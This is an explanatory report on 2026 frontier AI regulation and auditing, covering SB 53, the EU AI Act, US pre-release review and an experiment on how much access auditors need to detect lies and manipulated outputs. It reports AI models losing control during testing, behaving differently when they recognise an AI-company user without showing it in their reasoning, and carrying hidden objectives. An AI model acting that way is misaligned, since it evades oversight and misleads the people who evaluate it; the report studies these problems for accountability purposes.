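The AI Act requires more documents than the state laws, but fewer of them are public. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. Providers must also prepare information for businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

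No state law requires an equivalent summary. Companies use the Commission's template to list their main sources, including the web domains from which they collected the most text. A newspaper could use the summary to see whether a developer had relied heavily on its site, but an author probably couldn't find out whether a particular novel was in the data.

For models with systemic risk, providers must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing limit. Because companies plan training runs in advance, the notice can be due many months before release.

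The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Meta refused to sign it that month, but most of the relevant companies signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

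Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted safety framework and a report on each model's risks and safeguards. They promise the public only summaries of these documents, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries. By Bovens's definition, these commitments make a company more accountable to a regulator than SB 53 does, but potentially less transparent to everyone else.

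The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Those rules cover uses such as hiring, not general-purpose models. Providers of general-purpose models instead have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

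### One release under four laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It sells in all three states and the EU, and it has signed the Code. Staff start using the model in mid-January 2028, when all these laws will be in force unless legislators change them. The company releases the model on March 1, updates it on March 22 and revises its safety framework on April 3.

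The company must notify the AI Office once it knows that the training run will pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the office learns about the model first, probably in 2027. California gets some information about internal use from the company's next quarterly summary. If the company sent its last one on January 1, the next is due around April 1, a month after the model's public release. The summaries cover the risks of internal use in general, so they may contain little about this model.

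On March 1, the company publishes a system card that meets California's requirements and, with small additions, probably New York's and Illinois's. It also gives the AI Office its full model report and posts the summary of its training data. The Code lets a company acting in good faith send an interim report and finish the full one up to 15 business days later, in this case by March 22. No law sets a minimum testing period or requires the company to wait for government approval. If the company tested the model for three days, as Apollo Research did with GPT-6 Astra, it would only have to summarize what it did.

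The March 22 update is harder to judge. Suppose it makes the model better at controlling a computer and changes some safeguards. California's SB 53 requires a new report only if the result is a "substantially modified version". The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires the company to explain in its framework how it decides. Whether the company must publish a new report therefore depends on a test it wrote itself. OpenAI expected its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 to be subtle, and a company with the same expectation in 2028 would probably publish nothing.

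New York and Illinois follow California closely, so the same problem is likely to arise there, though New York's regulator could settle it with a rule. An Illinois auditor might also question the company's decision, perhaps months later. The EU is stricter, although the company makes the initial judgment there too. It has to keep its documentation up to date, and if the change undermines its stated reasons for considering the model safe enough, the Code calls for a new risk assessment and an updated report before the change reaches the market.

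The company's new framework of April 3 drops a promise to have outsiders test every model. Under the Code, the company must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, by April 10. In California it has until May 3 to publish the new text and a justification, and until then it could release another model under rules that the public hasn't seen. The justification may also be too general to mention the dropped promise. None of the laws prohibits the company from dropping the promise.

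In about five weeks, the company has prepared a system card, a training-data summary, a model report, and perhaps a revised version of each. It has also prepared a new framework, a confidential summary for California, filings for New York, and material for the Illinois auditor. This takes time that safety staff could otherwise spend on testing. A company that releases three models in six weeks, as Google did, might have to do much of the work three times.

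Regulators could reduce the part of this burden that comes from duplication. California already accepts a system card, which the largest developers publish anyway, and requires smaller frontier developers to publish only basic facts. The rest of the burden is hard to avoid if outsiders are to learn anything about each new model. Compliance would cost companies less if they released models less often, but legislators have not tried to require that.

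### Protection for employees who report problems

The accuracy of a company's documents depends on the honesty of the people who approve them, but employees may know when something is false or missing. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent these reports.

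Large developers must also set up an anonymous reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that whistleblowing contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

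The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The protections may not cover a contractor, or an engineer who trains models and notices that a colleague has hidden a test result. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53. But that law protects people who report illegal conduct, and releasing a dangerous model isn't necessarily illegal.

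Illinois's law also protects employees and creates confidential channels for their concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In the EU, the general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects a much wider group than California's law does, including contractors and job applicants.

### The first complaints under SB 53

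The first prominent allegation of an SB 53 violation came in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having High cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI hadn't put in place. OpenAI said the framework required them only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

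According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state law but did not announce an investigation.

This dispute shows a practical difficulty with making companies follow their own frameworks. A court would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised, in a document that OpenAI wrote and could revise. If the court found the wording ambiguous, it might also accept that OpenAI's claim to have complied was reasonable and made in good faith, which SB 53 allows as a defense against an accusation of false statement. The defense doesn't cover breaking the framework itself, so the company could still lose on that point.

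The breach of Hugging Face in the summer exposed other limits. A state official told lawmakers on August 10 that the incident did not meet the law's threshold for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Companies had by then been publishing frameworks and system cards under the law for seven months, but lawmakers couldn't tell from them whether the companies did what the documents described.

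Two weeks later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including one for a "kill switch" to shut a model down. In 2024, he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The bill would also have required yearly outside audits.

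### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) states that his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued on November 16.

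The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing models without adequate safeguards despite knowing they were dangerous, and of misleading the public about how careful the testing was. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. If these figures are right, the public knew about no more than a third of the incidents. The documents that SB 53 requires probably would not have revealed the larger number to the investigators.

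California says it got little from OpenAI, even with a subpoena. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint's description of OpenAI's response, which included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. OpenAI had said in August that it was isolating its test environments better and adding monitoring.

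The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53, which is not the main basis of Bonta's case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which could violate SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework. Because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that break other laws, SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly.

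The older laws have advantages for the state. They cover harms well below SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and they allow a court to order OpenAI to change its conduct and give up profits, while SB 53 provides only for fines. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted every person a business misled as a separate violation, and OpenAI has many users.

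### Enforcement in the EU

The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require changes and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also restrict a model's sale or order a company to withdraw the model. A company can be fined merely for refusing a request for information, even if its headquarters are outside the EU, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

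The AI Office appears not to have fined a model provider yet. It planned to rely first on technical discussions with companies, which it had already been holding for a year. The Commission called these discussions its "first tool of choice" and said they would continue, and perhaps intensify, after August. The AI Office would use its formal powers if discussions weren't enough. Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works, because they don't see the companies' full documents or the changes the AI Office asks for.

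Like California, the Commission used another law for its most visible case involving a generative model. In January 2026 it began investigating X over the chatbot Grok under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models would not take effect for another seven months.

Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found that the office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Frontier developers will have released several more generations of models by then.

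## Government review before release

Most disclosure laws let a company release a model without first showing it to any government. Since the summer of 2026, US government experts have been able to examine some models before release under a voluntary arrangement. The government then knows things about a model that the public doesn't, and the rules of the review aren't public.

### How the US review works

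President Donald Trump ordered the review on June 2, 2026, in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides after consulting other officials. The decision depends on classified tests of how well the model can hack.

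If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. The partners can use the model to strengthen their defenses before everyone else has it.

The 30-day period for government testing ends when a model is released to partners, although news reports often describe it as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on May 1 and to the public on June 1, government testers could start on April 1, two months before the public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still be following the order.

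The order doesn't authorize the government to require a license or approval for a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways the review could fail: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the time might be too short to find the risks. Because the review focuses on hacking, it also might not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

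The government already had some early access to AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, test major models before and after release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the department early access too, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Trump had repealed many of the previous administration's AI rules when he returned to office in 2025. O'Brien (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the June order but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled".

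### From 90 days to 30

The earlier draft of the executive order set a voluntary 90-day review window, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* instead describes the order as a retreat from a mandatory 90-day review to a voluntary 30-day one. Tech Policy Press reports that both the draft and the final order ruled out mandatory licensing. The confusion may come from officials' earlier talk of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them.

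Industry representatives objected that a 90-day review would slow releases. Ninety days was a long time by the standards of 2026. A review of that length for the first of Google's three summer Flash models would still have been going on when the third was ready.

### A framework that only participants can read

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details in a framework, and they met the August 1 deadline. On August 4 they went over it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Only companies taking part would see the details. Outsiders didn't know who the trusted partners would be or whether they could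 include foreign governments.

Forlini's sources said some smaller companies attended the meeting. But Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued in early September. Its complaint calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The group also wanted to know who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the government was relying on.

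On October 30, the government said it had found 30 relevant records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list the government provided instead. That list includes the framework, a seven-page Word document dated July 31. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. A judge could still order the government to release some of the material.

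### The restriction of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The government had already shown that it could act against a model without a voluntary framework. Forlini reports that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, soon after their release, by placing them under export controls. These controls normally restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreign countries and people. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before the company re-released them.

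This was a much more serious consequence than a $1 million fine under SB 53. It was also hard for other developers to learn from, because the government had not yet finished its framework and had no public threshold for taking such a step.

OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google said on July 21 that it had given officials early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. A company that has just seen the government pull a rival's newest models has a strong reason to agree to a voluntary review, though both companies might have cooperated anyway. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how actions like the one against Anthropic affect companies' compliance.

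### Fewer public test results

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had been the government's main AI testing unit and had published some of its findings. In June, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to the Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed sources. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies, so the government would still have information that the public no longer received.

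Those reports were useful because neither the model's developer nor a competitor wrote them. Knowing that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack, for example, could help a business choose a model, and few other sources offered such findings.

The pause was also part of a dispute over who should review models. According to the Journal's sources, some officials thought the June order assigned work that CAISI was already doing to a new group. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week earlier.

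Another government's tests could have filled part of the gap, but they also depend on companies' cooperation. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). People in the UK feared that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

OpenAI had just let the same institute test whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outside targets. Without a similar test of Anthropic's model, nobody could compare the two models on this point, and the UK government had to rely more on what Anthropic or the US chose to tell it.

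### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft had attended the August meeting on the framework but did not sign the accord.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

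1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved.

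The accord specifies who will audit the companies, which the 2023 White House commitments left open. But each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Dario Amodei signed it for Anthropic but called it only "a start".

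The administration's AI task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter. It has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

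The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force and the six companies met again and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting.

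None of these dates is a deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then release several models before the auditor had checked anything.

| Arrangement | Voluntary? | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Early review under the June order | Yes | The order, but not the framework or the hacking tests |
| Testing by CAISI | Yes | Reports until June 2026, when officials reportedly paused them |
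| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No | The restriction, but no threshold for using it again |
| White House Accord | Yes | The text, the signatories and the deadlines |

### The case for secrecy, and against it

A government has good reason to hide some of what it learns. If a test shows that a model can break into a particular kind of industrial control system, publishing the details could help an attacker. Even the list of tests could show a foreign intelligence service what the government isn't checking.

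Companies may also be more candid in private. A reviewer bound by confidentiality could, for example, read OpenAI's full report on Astra's safeguards instead of the public summary. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models, which system cards cover very little. But outsiders cannot tell whether companies have been more open. Storing so many secrets on federal computers would also make those systems a more attractive target for hackers.

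The main objection is that nobody can judge the reviewer. Astra's system card included both Irregular's outside test and OpenAI's own results, so readers could see that Irregular had missed some of the model's hacking ability. If the NSA missed something similar in a secret review, the public might not find out until someone used the model in an attack.

In a September 9 letter, 28 organizations asked Trump to publish the framework. They included the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute, as well as progressive groups such as Public Citizen. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories argued that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own rules. They also feared that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and give them too much influence over the government.

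The second fear is plausible because preparing for a review costs money. A large developer that knows the rules can plan its release around them, while a smaller one has to guess. The administration could reduce that advantage by briefing every developer that might have a covered model, even if it published nothing.

In its letter, the coalition accepts that the government may need to withhold parts of the framework, though The Next Web writes that the coalition doesn't address the security argument. The letter requests disclosure of the standards, the structure and how the review operates. The government could probably publish most of that without helping an attacker, since the order already names the agencies, the official who decides and the 30-day limit. Publishing the threshold for a covered model is riskier, because it might reveal what the classified tests measure. The government could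 keep the threshold secret and still publish how many models it has reviewed, how long each review took and whether the developer changed anything as a result.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the House of Representatives, would give the main role to a civilian agency and make more of the results public. It would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) sets out three levels of duties for companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in California.

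| Developer | Size, measured over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a safety framework and a redacted yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent | Also have a licensed outside organization assess its safety measures continuously |

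The licensed organization would judge whether a company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. This standard is hard to apply because the benefits may be spread over millions of users and the risk is of an event that has never happened. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

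The secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to explain the basis for each order and what the company must do to end it. The company could challenge the order in court, and Congress would receive a copy. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If such a law had been in force in June, the government would have had to follow this procedure to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or give a different reason for doing so.

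The bill would let companies redact their reports on new models to protect trade secrets and security, and it would not require government testing before each release. According to the sponsors' summary, the yearly audit would have to be published. The summary doesn't mention publishing the licensed organizations' assessments or ending the NSA's review, so that review could continue alongside the bill's requirements.

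The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Its sponsors are targeting laws in California, New York and Illinois. Companies would instead follow what the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte calls "a single, clear national standard". State attorneys general could help enforce the federal law, which would carry fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

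Three Republicans and three Democrats are sponsoring the bill. They introduced it on July 23, and it went to two House committees that day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached a vote of the full House by September 17. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

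## Outside audits and the access they need

Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028, and the companies in the White House Accord have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026. It isn't clear what those auditors will do. An "audit" can mean a few weeks of sending prompts to a model or years of access to a company's records and staff.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) sets a demanding definition of auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", plus a check of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper says this kind of auditing did not yet exist, although it counts a few recent reviews as examples of the weakest form. Its dozens of contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organizations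 that might do such audits, so some contributors have an interest in demand for audits.

### An audit, step by step

Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to test every new model's hacking ability before staff use it widely, and to stop work on any model that scores above a threshold. The company trained 20 models last year. This example is invented, but the steps follow Brundage and colleagues.

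The company and the auditor first agree on which models, risks and period the audit will cover. A narrow scope can make the audit worthless. If it covers only models on sale to the public, the auditor won't see a more dangerous research model that staff use every day. Auditors should therefore be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

The auditor also needs something to check the company against. This can be the company's own claim, such as that it tested all 20 models, or an outside standard for whether the tests were any good. A company with a very lenient threshold could pass the first check and fail the second. The auditor should write down the questions, measurements and pass marks beforehand to avoid adjusting them to suit the results.

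The auditor then asks for access. To check this promise, it needs a full list of the models, records of the computing power used to train them, the test logs, and the date staff could first use each model. It also needs access to some of the models, including versions without safeguards.

During the tests and interviews, the auditor reruns some of the company's evaluations and compares the dates in the logs. It asks the safety team whether anyone pressed them for an early answer, and engineers whether they used a model before its test. The interviews are needed because a form may show that a review took place but not that it lasted only ten minutes.

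The company sees the draft findings and can point out factual errors or supply missing evidence. The auditor records these responses and decides whether to change the findings.

The auditor must also state how confident it is. Suppose it examined five of the 20 models, chosen at random, and found that the company had tested all five. If the company had skipped the test for two of the 20, the chance that the sample contained neither would be:

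(15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19) ≈ 55%

This audit would miss the problem more often than not, so an honest auditor would report only that it found no violation in its sample.

The company's board receives the full report, and regulators may receive it too. The public gets a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. The summary should list anything the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access. However, companies and auditors often disagree about who controls publication.

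### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels, according to how much readers can rely on them:

| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions, some with safeguards off, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Anything the company conceals |
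| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, computing records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Years | All models and training data, all relevant staff and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

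The costs are rough estimates. The group recommends the lowest level for every frontier developer and, in the near term, the second level for the most advanced ones. In January it thought the third level might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if companies and funders invested soon.

Auditors at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but they mostly assume that the company is honest. California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the company publicly disclosed only a fraction of its testing incidents. If that is true, an auditor at the lowest level, who relies heavily on the company's own statements, could easily have repeated the company's count.

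### Kinds of access

Most outside evaluators can only send prompts to a model and read its replies, as any customer can. With this black-box access, a single success is enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous, but failed attempts are much less useful for proving that it can't, since the tester may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have held back.

Slightly deeper access includes the model's probabilities. A language model gives a probability to each candidate for the next piece of text, then picks one. An auditor who can see these probabilities can tell when a model refused a request but almost complied.

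An auditor with the model's weights can study its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from a prompt to a reply. The auditor can also retrain the model, for example to find out what it would do if someone removed its tendency to refuse.

Training records show where a model came from. They include the data, the logs and an account of how the company used its computing power. If the company used far more than its known models needed, an auditor can ask what else it trained.

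Auditors can learn how a company makes decisions from its staff and documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that "these auditors need access to people, primarily." In his view, an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them can't get anything done.

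A 2025 exercise offers some evidence that auditors need more than a model's outputs. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team with only outside access failed (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). Models may also behave differently for an auditor. Krywko reports that the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks from users with different identities, and that answers to AI company employees tended to be more cautious, though the differences were small on average. But newer models' written reasoning no longer showed that they had recognized the user, so an auditor reading only text would struggle to spot the change.

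But deeper access doesn't always help much. Goyal and colleagues cite another comparison in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that read its text.

Companies resist giving deeper access because they could lose trade secrets or have their weights stolen, but they sometimes make exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has given some testers early model versions, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's written reasoning. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, it asked outsiders to review its testing methods instead of running the tests, because few organizations had the equipment to repeat them. OpenAI changed the tests in response to the reviewers' comments, but the reviewers still had to rely on OpenAI to run them.

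Secure computing can reduce the conflict. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google trial in which outside evaluators tested a model inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its operator can't read. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the test questions or train a model on them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model several versions behind Google's latest. A similar 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK government used only public material, including OpenAI's old GPT-2.

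The Google trial solved the problem of leaked test questions, but it didn't let the evaluators examine the model's internals. An enclave could in principle also run an auditor's program on the model's activations and release only the result.

### An experiment on access, data and computing power

Arguments about access usually assume that more is better. In work published in November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested this assumption by varying an auditor's access to the model, number of queries, and computing power.

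Their auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, trained to answer one question about another model. They measured its computing power by its number of parameters. They trained the probe 64 times for each of many combinations of the three resources and recorded how well it did.

| Task | Models audited | Data | Parameters in the probe | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating unfairness | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Queries and computing power |
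| Detecting manipulated evidence | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Detecting lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one layer, near the output |

A neural network works in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The researchers opened them one at a time, from the one nearest the output back toward the input.

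#### Unfairness

The classifiers in the unfairness task made yes-or-no predictions about invented people in two groups. The probe had to estimate the gap between the groups:

Fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If a classifier approved 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap in approval rates would be 0.15. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

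This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough outputs already has the necessary information.

#### Manipulated evidence

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers made this hard to catch by choosing the most similar input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

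The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A probe with access to only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries or parameters it had. Access to the model's raw numerical score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

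Together these gains bring the average to only about 0.7, though the probes did better with more data. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little further difference. A bigger probe also made little difference, except at the smallest sizes. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it contained input details that later layers had discarded. A developer can easily swap one answer, but it would have to fake many internal numbers consistently to fool an auditor who sees them all.

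#### Lies

For lie detection, the researchers used real language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged about 450 statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had those instructions and misjudged a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

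Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less:

| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Using 30 times as much data didn't quite make up for one missing layer. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 conversations.

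The models differed a great deal. From the text alone, a probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, the only one where deeper layers kept helping. An access rule based on tests of Gemma could be too weak for Mistral's model.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training, such as a model denying knowledge to a user who says they want to cause harm. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the score fell to about 0.5 on two of the models, no better than guessing. More data often made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

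#### What simulated auditors can show

The experiment is good evidence that the access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is testing. An auditor checking for discrimination may do better to request additional queries instead of the weights. An auditor checking whether the model lies could begin by requesting the activations of a single layer, which a company may be more willing to provide.

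It is much weaker evidence about how well an audit of a frontier company would work. The classifiers in two of the tasks had five inputs each, while a frontier model can receive almost any text. The researchers also trained their probes on examples with known answers, but nobody can give an auditor a thousand labeled examples of a company's real deceptions. The poor results on new kinds of lies suggest that artificial examples are not a good substitute.

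The simulated developer also cheated in a fairly simple way, swapping one response for another without altering the internal numbers to match a false answer. The experiment included no documents or staff interviews, so it can't show how useful those are, though a real auditor might catch the same developer by asking an engineer.

The paper's trade-off charts may be too optimistic because they show the best of 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor wouldn't know which run was best. Other results may be too pessimistic, since better methods might achieve more with the same resources.

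### Findings that expire

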